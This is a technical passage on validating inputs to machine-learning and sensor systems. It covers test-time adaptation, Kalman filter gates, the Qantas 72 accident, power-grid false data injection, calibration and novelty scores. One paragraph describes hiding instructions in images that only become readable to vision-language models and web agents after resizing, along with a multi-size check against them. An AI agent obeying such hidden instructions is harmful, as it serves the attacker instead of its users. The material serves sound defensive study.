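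The method works when the whole batch has shifted in the same way. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions so that each batch contained a mixture, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The error rate also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because networks get them wrong. Recomputing the statistics can re-center the network's internal values but can't add features it never learned. For a large network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the method made results slightly worse.

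The same experiments support keeping the frozen training statistics for use in a gate, because the distance between them and the statistics of the corrupted images predicted the network's error well. A line fitted to results for one corruption estimated accuracy under that corruption to within 1 or 2 percentage points, but a line fitted to a different corruption of the same general type was off by 5 to 15 points. An operator facing a new fault should expect the larger error.

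Later methods also change some of the network's weights while it is in use, often to make its predictions more confident. This is one form of test-time adaptation, which means adjusting a model to the inputs it receives in use. Making predictions more confident works badly if they are wrong. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that some inputs cause such large updates that the model can collapse. It also found that networks with batch normalisation are less stable than those with other kinds of normalisation when batches are small or contain several kinds of shift.

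Results can differ greatly between tasks. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), a method called SHOT raised the score on a set of medical tissue images from 62.3% to 80.3%, but lowered the score on a set of online comments from 55.4% to 13.9%. The researchers had picked the best-performing settings for each method, which an operator without correct answers couldn't do.

Adaptation can also do harm when the original network already handles the input well. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found small performance losses on a few mild corruptions of this kind. It found no collapse over 256 consecutive batches, which is reassuring, but a system that operates all day would run for much longer.

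Small batches are still a problem. *CAMA* (2026), a method for models that process both images and text, shrinks its estimates when a batch is small. With batches of four, this improved accuracy by 7 to 21 percentage points on three benchmarks. Drones are an even harder case because their camera frames arrive one at a time and consecutive frames are nearly identical. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) uses no batch statistics. It also describes earlier safeguards, such as restoring the original model at fixed intervals or monitoring for signs of collapse.

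### Inputs that affect other people's results

When a network's normalisation statistics are frozen, its result for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch. If the statistics adapt to each batch, anyone who supplies part of a batch can influence the results for the rest. For example, if a retailer uses such a network to sort customers' photographs of damaged goods in batches, one customer's images could change how the network classifies another's.

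*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on ImageNet-C with batches of 200 images. For all six adaptation methods tested, an attacker who controlled 10 of the images could make the network give a chosen label to one specific untouched image in at least 92.8% of trials. In a separate test, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the untouched images from 48% to 79%.

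The attacker in these experiments knew the model and could read the whole batch, which few outsiders could do. Blending in the training statistics helped, as it does with small batches. Combining this with frozen statistics in the last few layers cut the attack's success rate by about 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker with more images in the batch could still succeed. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) presents a newer attack designed to be harder to notice, and observes that these methods implicitly assume the incoming data is trustworthy.

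An operator who needs adaptation can reduce the risk by computing the statistics only from trusted sources. For the drone, that might mean its own camera. A retailer cannot do this with customers' photographs, so frozen statistics are safer there.

### When the gate and the model receive different inputs

If preprocessing changes an input after a gate has checked it, the gate's result may not hold for the version the model uses.

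Image resizing often causes such a mismatch. Suppose the sales agent receives a 4,000-pixel-wide screenshot of a spreadsheet, and a separate text-recognition program correctly confirms that the figures are legible at full size. The screenshot passes the gate, but if the agent's model then shrinks it to 1,000 pixels wide, a decimal point may vanish and $12.40 may look like $1240. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) identifies this kind of loss as a major source of errors in vision-language models, which take both images and text. Even models that support high resolution may shrink or crop an image that exceeds their limit.

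Resizing can also change what an image appears to show. Some common methods compute the smaller image from only a fraction of the original pixels. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which only three of nine pixels affect the result. Someone who controls those few pixels can make a picture that looks like a cat at full size and a dog after shrinking. This doesn't depend on any weakness in the model, which may correctly classify the shrunken image.

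The same effect can hide text. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found that models could often read hidden instructions after extreme shrinking but rarely after moderate shrinking. Only about 4% of their attempts changed a web agent's behavior. A check that compared an image at several sizes cut the success rate from 61% to 24%.

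Researchers disagree somewhat about how well defences against manipulated resizing work. Quiring and colleagues proposed cleaning the pixels that the resizing method uses, and reported that this stopped even attackers who knew about the defence. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most existing defences ineffective against an attacker who exploits weaknesses in both the model and the resizing. Detection has had better results. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replaced the whole resized image.

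Text has a similar problem because the same content can have several encodings. The "é" in "Café Nord" may be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two forms look the same on screen, but a program that compares them byte by byte will treat them as different. If the sales table uses one form and the table of targets uses the other, the agent may conclude that the store has no target. Visually identical strings can also become different tokens, the units of text that a language model processes (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, *Certified Interface Aliases*, 2026).

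Software handles equivalent forms of the same text by canonicalising them, which means converting them all to a single standard form. Validating an input before canonicalising it is a known weakness, listed as *CWE-180* in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. For example, a file path can start in an approved folder and then lead back out of it. A gate that checks only the start of the path will approve it, and the program will then open a file outside the folder.

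The remedy is to validate input in the form the model will receive. The software should decode and canonicalise text once, check the result, and pass that same result to the model. MITRE warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second pass can introduce dangerous content after the check. For images, the software should resize first and give the gate and the model the same resized copy. The MCP client described earlier breaks this rule if it validates a tool's structured result but gives the model the separate text copy.

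Normalisation may remove a unit label or the difference between 70 and 200, so the gate has to check the raw reading as well as the final form.

A check on the final form also can't recover details that preprocessing removed. Cakiroglu and colleagues constructed pairs of images that had different correct answers but became bit-for-bit identical after resizing. Their method worked for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined. Any check that receives only the resized image must give the same result for both images in a pair, so on average it can do no better than chance. Asking the model to look again or reason for longer doesn't help. The system has to go back to the original image and send the model a different version, such as a close-up of the part in question.

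## Consistency across sensors and over time

A lidar reading of 0.1 m passes a range check even when the drone is at 66 m, so the flight software also has to compare each reading with a prediction from earlier readings or with another sensor's output.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as altitude, from noisy readings. At each step it predicts the next value and the uncertainty of that prediction, then uses the new reading to correct both. Many systems put a check called a validation gate between the prediction and the correction. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, gives the standard form. Let x̂ be the predicted state, P the covariance of its error, H the matrix that converts a state into the reading the sensor should give, and R the covariance of the sensor noise. When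 a reading z arrives, the software computes

ν = z − Hx̂

S = HPHᵀ + R

The difference ν is called the innovation. S is the covariance that ν should have if the model is right, and it combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. The gate accepts the reading if

νᵀS⁻¹ν ≤ τ

For a single altimeter, the left side is ν²/S, the square of a z-score. If the errors are normally distributed, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each value in the reading, so engineers can look up the threshold τ. With one value, 99% of good readings fall below 6.63.

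Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 100 m with P = 7 m², and the altimeter has R = 9 m². The altimeter measures altitude directly, so H = 1 and S = 16. A reading of 112 m gives

12² / 16 = 9

and the gate rejects it. At that moment the gate accepts readings from about 89.7 m to 110.3 m. This interval moves with the drone, unlike a fixed range, and it narrows when the filter is more certain.

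### Slow drift and repeated rejection

After accepting a reading, the filter moves its estimate toward that reading by a fraction K = P/(P + R) of the difference between them, here 7/16. A faulty reading that passes the gate therefore shifts the prediction that the gate compares with the next reading.

Suppose the drone hovers at 100 m and takes one reading a second, but the altimeter drifts upward by 0.1 m per reading. Leaving noise aside, the gap between reading and prediction grows until each correction cancels the new drift, which happens at 0.1/K, or about 0.23 m. The statistic is then about 0.003, far below the rejection threshold of 6.63. After ten minutes the estimate is about 60 m too high, and the drift has caused no rejections. Even a drift of 4 m per reading would pass, because the gap would settle at 9.1 m.

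Averaging the innovations helps detect fast drifts, because the average should be zero. A drift of 1 m per reading shifts it to 2.3 m, which is three standard errors from zero after about 28 readings. A drift of 0.1 m per reading would take about 2,750 readings to reach that level, and the estimate would be off by 275 m by then.

A sudden fault can also pass the gate if it lasts. When the gate rejects a reading, the filter can't correct its prediction, so P grows and the gate widens. Suppose P grows by 3.06 m² per step, the amount that keeps it at 7 when the gate accepts every reading. If the altimeter is stuck at 112 m, the statistic falls from 9.0 to 7.6 and then to 6.5. The gate accepts the third reading, and the estimate jumps by 7 m.

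The gate widens so that it doesn't keep rejecting correct readings, as a gate of fixed width might do indefinitely if a gust really had lifted the drone to 112 m. But it also widens when a sensor is stuck, so it eventually accepts wrong readings too, and a larger error only delays this. With the same numbers, if a lidar kept reporting 0.1 m at a true height of 66 m, the gate would reject 209 readings over about three and a half minutes before accepting one. Engineers should therefore limit the number of consecutive rejections and have the drone switch to a fallback when it reaches the limit.

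The gate can also become too narrow. Some systems adjust R in flight so that the average of the statistic matches its theoretical value, which is 1 for a single altimeter. As Or shows, this goes wrong if the average includes only accepted readings. The gate has removed the largest values, so the average is too low even when the model is perfect. The software then lowers R as if the sensor were less noisy than it is, which tightens the gate.

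How much this matters depends on the threshold. If software keeps rescaling S until the accepted readings average 1, S settles at about 90% of its true value with a 99% gate, which then rejects 1.5% of good readings instead of 1%. With a 95% gate, S falls to about 47% of its true value, and the gate rejects about 18% of good readings instead of 5%. Or's correction divides the statistic by the known factor by which the gate shrinks it. In a simulated tracking problem, this kept the noise estimate close to the true value.

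### Voting, medians and held values

A second altimeter can reveal a drift that the gate misses, but if the two disagree, the software can't determine which is wrong. With three, it can use the median. Suppose the drone is at 66 m, and the lidar reports 0.1 m, the barometer 65 m and the camera network 67 m. The mean is 44 m, which is 22 m too low, while the median is 65 m, which is 1 m too low. However wrong a single sensor is, it can't move the median outside the range of the other two.

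During short interruptions, the software can hold the last good value, but that value goes out of date as the drone moves. The software also needs a rule for which reading to trust when the hold ends.

Voting works only if the sensors usually fail separately. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1 time in 10,000. If their faults are independent, two or more will be wrong at once about 3 times in 100 million. If 1% of the faults have a cause that affects all three, they will fail together 1 time in a million, which is more than 30 times as often. A second lidar on the Amazon drones, running the same updated software, might well have reported the same false height as the first.

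Sensors of different types share fewer causes of error, but they are harder to compare. On a drone, a barometer measures height relative to a reference pressure, and a lidar measures the distance to whatever is below. If the drone flies level over a 20 m building, the lidar reading drops by 20 m and the barometer reading doesn't change, though both are right. A strict limit on disagreement would reject these good readings, so engineers have to loosen the limit or give the software a map of the buildings.

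The sales agent has the same problem with sources. If a faulty query counts every order twice, a dashboard that uses the same query will show the same doubled total. The payment processor's records could expose the error because they don't depend on the query. They would also differ from the sales total for ordinary reasons, such as refunds and payments that arrive a few days late.

### Qantas flight 72

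On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to faulty data from one unit and a flaw in the rule for holding a remembered value.

The aircraft had three air data units, each of which supplied a measurement of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the flight computers automatically pushed the nose down when the angle was too high.

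For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units. For the angle of attack, Airbus was wary of a shared error. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two on the right could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. On a test flight in December 1991, an early version of the software did reject the correct unit because the other two were temporarily wrong. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm. The final version used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and it followed these rules:

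- The computers compared all three sensors with their median 25 times a second. If one differed by more than a set amount for over 1 second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
- If sensor 1 or 2 differed from the median even briefly, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- When the hold ended, they took the average of the current readings from sensors 1 and 2, without first checking it against the median.

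Two minutes before the accident, unit 1 began sending brief false values (spikes) marked as valid. It had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. One spike in the angle of attack started a 1.2-second hold but was too short for the computers to reject the unit. When the hold ended, a second spike had begun. Sensor 1 reported 50.6° and sensor 2 reported 2.3°, so the computers used an angle of about 26°. Units 2 and 3 were working normally, so the median of the three would have stayed near the true value.

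The computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° in the nose-down direction. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's summary of its investigation.

The aircraft also had backup computers. After the first dive, its fault monitoring transferred control of the elevators to one of them, but that computer used the same algorithm and commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first.

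The 10° command came from two protections, one contributing 4° and the other 6°. A larger spike would have done less harm, because if the averaged angle had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched to a mode that turns off the 4° protection.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. The algorithm filtered out almost all the spikes on that flight, and in 2006 the same unit produced spikes for half an hour with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. The long record is good evidence that the algorithm handled ordinary faults, but it contained very few tests of repeated spikes. The unit's maker had recorded only three episodes of this failure in over 128 million hours of operation.

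During development, Airbus had considered single spikes, sudden steps and steadily rising values. It had also identified that two units could fail in the same way, but judged this extremely improbable. Nobody had listed repeated spikes as a way the unit could fail, so no test included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically working through the possible inputs in each mode of operation, especially at the change between modes. Any gate with a fallback likewise needs tests for the moment when the fallback ends.

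Airbus's new algorithm still averages sensors 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold. It checks in more ways whether the three sensors agree and monitors each one for oscillation, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. If it finds a problem, it rejects the affected unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Qantas had installed the first version of the fix on all its A330s by November 2009.

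### False data that passes the test

Accidental faults rarely produce false readings that agree in detail, but an attacker can. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how to get such readings past the standard check on a power grid's meters.

A grid operator needs to know the state of the whole network, such as the voltage angle at each junction. Control-center software estimates it from hundreds of meters. In the simplified, linear model that the paper uses,

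z = Hx + e

where z holds the m meter readings, x the n state variables and e the measurement errors. The matrix H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. There are more readings than unknowns, so the software finds the best fit by weighted least squares:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives precise meters more weight. The software then computes the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the readings and the values implied by the estimate. If the residual's length exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. With suitably scaled normal errors, the squared length follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom.

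Now suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by some vector c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, and the new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This equals the original residual, so if the original readings passed, the false ones pass too, however large c is. A stricter threshold doesn't help, since it would reject the true readings just as often.

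For example, suppose three identical altimeters measure one unknown altitude, so H is a column of three ones. If the readings are 99, 100 and 101 m, the estimate is 100 m and the residuals are −1, 0 and 1. An attacker who adds 20 m to all three readings raises the estimate to 120 m without changing the residuals. If the attacker can alter only the first two, the readings become 119, 120 and 101 m. The estimate is then 113.3 m, and the sum of squared residuals rises from 2 to about 229. With a noise variance of 1 m², the 99% limit is 9.21, so the check detects the attack.

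No attacker is needed for the first case. A shared error of 20 m, such as a wrong reference pressure, has the same effect.

The same thing can happen in a sales table. Suppose the agent checks that the stores' revenues add up to the region's total. Someone who can edit the table adds $10,000 to one store and $10,000 to the total, and the check still passes.

### How much access an attacker needs

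Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated their attack on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses (junctions). In each grid, an attacker who could choose which meters to alter needed only four to introduce some error without changing the residual. For the largest grid, with 1,122 meters, an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about 0.11 seconds. Four meters are enough because most meters depend on only a few nearby state variables, and a change in one variable may affect just four readings.

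An attacker usually needed ten or fewer meters to change a particular variable, and 55 to 140 to change ten chosen variables in the largest grid. An attacker with access to random meters needed far more, roughly 30% to 70% of the grid's meters, for a reasonable chance of finding any undetectable attack.

These numbers assume that the attacker knows H and can change the readings at the meters or in transit to the control center. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version with the same title, call both requirements difficult. A grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and outages, and many meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something wrong. The small number of meters is therefore a poor measure of the total effort, but it does show that the residual test does little to stop an attacker who already has this knowledge and access.

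Real grids follow nonlinear equations, z = h(x) + e, so adding Hc to the readings no longer leaves the residual exactly unchanged. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, a 2026 review, says this helps the operator unless the attacker knows the estimated state. Such an attacker can add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings, and the false estimate x̂ + c then gives the same residual as x̂ gave with the original readings.

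The attacker may not need the details of the grid either. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained a neural network on past measurements, with the general form of the power equations built in, and used it to generate false readings for test grids with 14 to 200 buses. They argue that a residual test can't reliably catch false readings that stay close to the set of physically possible ones, because the test measures how far readings are from that set. They conclude that operators need defences besides consistency tests.

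### Protected meters and later detectors

One defence is to protect some of the sensors. With three altimeters, securing any one of them is enough, because the attacker can no longer shift all three together. In a grid, the readings from the protected meters must be enough to determine every state variable. Any nonzero c would then change at least one protected reading, and the attacker can't make that change. The 300-bus test grid has 299 state variables, so the operator would have to protect at least 299 well-chosen meters out of 1,122. Protecting fewer meters makes an attack harder but leaves some errors undetectable.

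Measurements from outside the compromised system can do the same job. On a grid, these can come from phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly using synchronized clocks. Operators can also secure the communication channels, or deliberately change the grid's configuration so that the attacker's copy of H is out of date. All of these need new equipment or changes to the grid, which is one reason researchers keep looking for better tests of the data already available.

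*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) finds that neural networks used to produce false readings learn the predictable part of the data but reproduce too little of the random meter noise. As a result, the false readings agree more closely than real ones would. In the altimeter example, three readings of exactly 120 m would be suspicious for this reason.

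Their test therefore raises an alarm when the residual is either too large or too small. On simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses, it caught 89% to 99% of attacks from three kinds of neural network, with false alarms on about 4% of normal data. The usual test, which flags only large residuals, caught at most 5%. Three standard outlier detectors applied to the same residuals caught no more than 6%, because they flag data far from the normal cases and these attacks were unusually close to their center.

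The new test depends on knowing what normal noise looks like. In experiments where the noise had a different distribution or was correlated between meters, it caught between 70% and 88% of attacks. It also can't catch the original attack of Liu, Ning and Reiter, which adds Hc to genuine readings and so leaves their noise unchanged.

*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks on Power Systems* (2026) adds constraints based on the closed loops that the grid's lines form. On test grids with 14 to 118 buses, adding these constraints separated normal readings from machine-generated attacks better than methods that used only data. False readings built with the exact H would satisfy the constraints too, because the readings and the constraints follow from the same equations.

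Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who know about their detector. Stopping a network's training early, before its output became too smooth, didn't help the attacker much. Whenever the usual test's detection rate fell to 6% or less, the new test's rate was still at least 73%. An attacker who knew each meter's approximate noise level could more simply add random noise to the generated readings.

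## Confidence thresholds and novelty scores for single inputs

A consistency check needs a second sensor or an earlier reading to compare with. Sometimes there is neither, as when the drone arrives over a customer's garden and a network has to judge from one camera frame whether the landing spot is clear. The gate can still use the network's confidence in its answer and a score for how much the frame differs from the training data.

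### When to act on an uncertain answer

Let p be the probability that the network's answer is right. Acting on a wrong answer costs c_e, and acting on a right one costs nothing. Rejecting the answer costs c_r either way, because the drone has to use a fallback such as climbing and taking another picture. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_e, so the drone should act when

(1 − p)c_e ≤ c_r

which rearranges to

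p ≥ 1 − c_r/c_e

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in machines that read printed characters. If the penalty is 1 for rejecting and 20 for an error, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If the penalty for an error is 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.999. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold falls to 0 and the drone should always act.

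Engineers describe such a gate by its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and its selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it accepts. For example, take 1,000 frames. The network is 99% confident on 700 of them, 90% confident on 200 and 60% confident on 100. If these figures are accurate, it makes 7, 20 and 40 errors in the three groups. With costs of 1 and 20, the totals are:

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
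|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 6.7% | 1,340 |
| 0.85 | 90% | 3.0% | 640 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 1.0% | 440 |
| Reject everything | 0% | none | 1,000 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the gate rejects 300 frames, including 240 for which the network's output was correct. Rejecting those 240 is worthwhile because the gate also prevents 60 serious errors.

All this depends on p being accurate. If the network's confidence is 96% but it is right only 90% of the time, the drone acts with an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from rejecting. High thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95% sure that errors occur no more than once in 1,000 answers, an engineer needs about 3,000 test answers with no errors.

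### Making confidence match accuracy

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. In a well-calibrated network, about 95 of every 100 answers with 95% confidence are correct. Many networks are overconfident, and temperature scaling is a common correction. A classifier's last layer computes a number called a logit, z, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

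p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. After training, engineers choose the value of T that gives the highest probability to the correct answers in a separate labelled set. If the logits for "clear", "obstructed" and "water" are 6, 2 and 0, the probability of "clear" is 98% at T = 1 and 84% at T = 2. With a threshold of 95%, the drone would land at T = 1 but not at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

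A common measure of calibration groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. This average can understate the gap among the answers a gate accepts. Suppose a network reports 98% confidence on half its answers and gets 90% of those right. It reports 80% confidence on the other half and gets 80% right. The average gap is 4 points, but a gate with a threshold of 0.95 accepts only the first half, where the gap is 8 points.

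### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. For a drone that uses a neural network to estimate its height from camera images, engineers might collect one frame from each of 99 flights, measure the true height for each, and sort the network's errors by size. For a 90% interval they take the 90th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 2.4 m, the drone treats each new height estimate as accurate to within 2.4 m.

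The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works. If the new frame comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The formal requirement is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 frames leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Calibrating on 99 consecutive frames from one flight would violate this requirement.

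The 90% is an average over all frames. Suppose 89 of the 99 frames show grass, with errors all below 2 m, and 10 show snow, with errors from 2.4 m to 6 m in steps of 0.4 m. An interval of ±2.4 m then contains the true height in every grass frame but only one of the ten snow frames. If winter raises the share of snow frames from 10% to 60%, the interval will contain the true height only about 46% of the time.

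Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed, in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, how weighting can restore the guarantee. Each past error gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is 0.6/0.1 = 6 for snow and 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 for grass. The software then adds up weights instead of counting errors, and includes the new frame's own weight as if its error were infinite. It takes the smallest error q for which the past errors up to q hold at least 90% of the total weight. For a new snow frame, the total is about 105.6, so the errors up to q need a weight of 95. That takes all ten snow errors, and the interval widens to ±6 m.

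Engineers usually have to estimate the weights from unlabelled new frames. The method also assumes that p(y|x) hasn't changed and that the old data contains some examples of everything in the new data. If none of the 99 frames had shown snow, there would be no snow errors to weight. Even in this example, the unequal weights leave the 99 frames with about as much information as 26 equally weighted ones.

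For a classifier, conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of an interval, and a gate can accept an answer only if the set contains a single label. A 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, not to the accepted answers alone. If 400 of 1,000 sets have two labels and all 400 include the correct one, the 100 misses that the guarantee allows could all be among the 600 single-label sets, and one in six accepted answers would be wrong.

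### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Engineers fit both the temperature and the conformal interval to familiar data, so neither corrects a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so a network trained on "clear", "obstructed" and "water" has to divide all its probability among those three even if the frame shows a bonfire.

Confidence can also grow with distance from the training data. A simple two-class model trained on values of x between −2 and 2 might compute the probability of one class as 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). That probability is 88% at x = 1 and 99.9999998% at x = 10, which is far from any training example.

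Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues measured how shift affects calibration in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). As they corrupted images more heavily, both accuracy and calibration got worse for every method they tested. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but was much less effective under strong corruption. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best under corruption.

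Newer networks are still often confident about images unlike those they were trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When each confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, it also accepted, on average, more than 60% of pictures from other sources. A text model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, and similar thresholds accepted more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets. But one of those datasets contains the same kind of question, so many of the confident answers may have been right.

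A language model can also reject a question by saying it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, counting only the factual questions that the model fails to answer correctly.

This rate leaves out the questions that a model gets right, so it doesn't measure the overall share of wrong answers. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half the rest gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, as does one that answers 50% correctly and guesses wrong on a fifth of the rest. The first model is worse at declining when it doesn't know the answer. A developer should test how often the model guesses instead of declining before relying on the sales agent to admit that it doesn't know a fact.

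### Four kinds of novelty score

A novelty score measures how unlike the training data an input is, and a gate rejects inputs that score above a limit.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. If it is low, the gate treats the input as unfamiliar. This needs no extra computation, but softmax discards the overall size of the logits, so logits of 6, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 3, −1 and −3. A variant, the energy score, uses log Σ exp(z_k), where z_k are the logits. This is about 6 for the first set and 3 for the second.

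The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the values in the layer just before the output. Engineers run the training inputs through the network, then compute the mean features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ. For a new input with features h, the score is

d² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The expression has the same form as the Kalman filter's gate, with features in place of sensor readings. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 and the class mean is (0, 0), an input at (3, 0) scores 9/4 = 2.25, while one at (0, 3) scores 9/0.25 = 36. Both inputs are 3 units from the mean, but the second scores higher because it differs in a feature that hardly varies in the training data.

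A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new input's features to the closest training example, or to the k-th closest. It doesn't assume that the data has a particular shape. For example, if the training features form two equally large clusters at −5 and 5, an input at 0 lies at the mean, so a score based on a single bell curve would treat it as normal. Its nearest-neighbour score would be about 5, because the closest training example is that far away. But the software has to store the training features and search them for every input.

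A density model estimates how concentrated the training data is around each point, and the gate rejects inputs where the density is low. A Gaussian mixture does this by adding several bell curves together. A normalizing flow learns a reversible function g that turns the features into standard normal values, and computes

p(h) = N(g(h); 0, I) × |det J|

where N is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The last factor corrects for stretching. If g doubles every distance, the same data covers twice the length after the transformation, so the original density is twice as high.

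Researchers usually compare novelty scores by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. They also report the false-accept rate at 5% false rejects, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs the gate accepts when its limit is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A drone that checks ten frames a second would need a looser limit to avoid frequent false rejects, and would therefore accept more unfamiliar frames.

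No score works best on every kind of unfamiliar input. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the softmax score falsely accepted 20% of a set of cropped scene photographs, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted 93%. On pictures of textures, the softmax score accepted 50% and the Mahalanobis distance 39%. An engineer who doesn't know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose between the two scores from these figures.

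The test data can also be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data. The AUROC was 0.326, much worse than chance, and rose to 0.911 when the researchers corrected the mistake.

### Why foreign images can get a higher density

Density, which seems the most direct measure of familiarity, can be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures.

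The researchers attributed this to pixel statistics. House-number images have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. Lowering an image's contrast also raised its density.

Foreign inputs can have a much higher density than typical training examples. Suppose the training data has 100 independent, normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density at x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. For a typical training example, ‖x‖² is about 100, so its log density is about 50 below the peak. For foreign inputs with the same mean but half the standard deviation, ‖x‖² is about 25, so their log density is only about 12.5 below the peak. Their density is therefore about e^37.5, or 2 × 10¹⁶, times that of a typical training example. Yet almost no training examples lie that close to the centre, because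 the region there has too little volume to contain much of the data, even at high density.

A gate that rejects only low-density inputs would accept all these foreign inputs. One remedy is to also reject inputs whose density is too high, much as the power-grid test in the previous section flags readings that agree too closely. But Li and colleagues point out that a typical input can be defined in several ways, which can lead to very different decisions.

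Li and colleagues also object more generally that the probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), and the density p(x) is only the denominator. In a one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign ones follow a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −3 and 3 have equal density under the familiar distribution, so a density gate treats them alike. But the ratio is about 55 at 3 and 0.0003 at −3. Density also depends on how engineers encode the data. A model given the logarithm of revenue may rank the same sales figures differently from one given the revenue itself.

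Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, likewise argue for likelihood ratios, which they consider a principled method and not just a repair for density scores. The ratio requires p(x|foreign), which nobody has in advance, so engineers need a substitute. For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes comparing a model fine-tuned on familiar text with the original model, which can serve as the substitute because it learned from a wide range of text. A passage is probably familiar if the fine-tuned model gives it a much higher probability than the original does.

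### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

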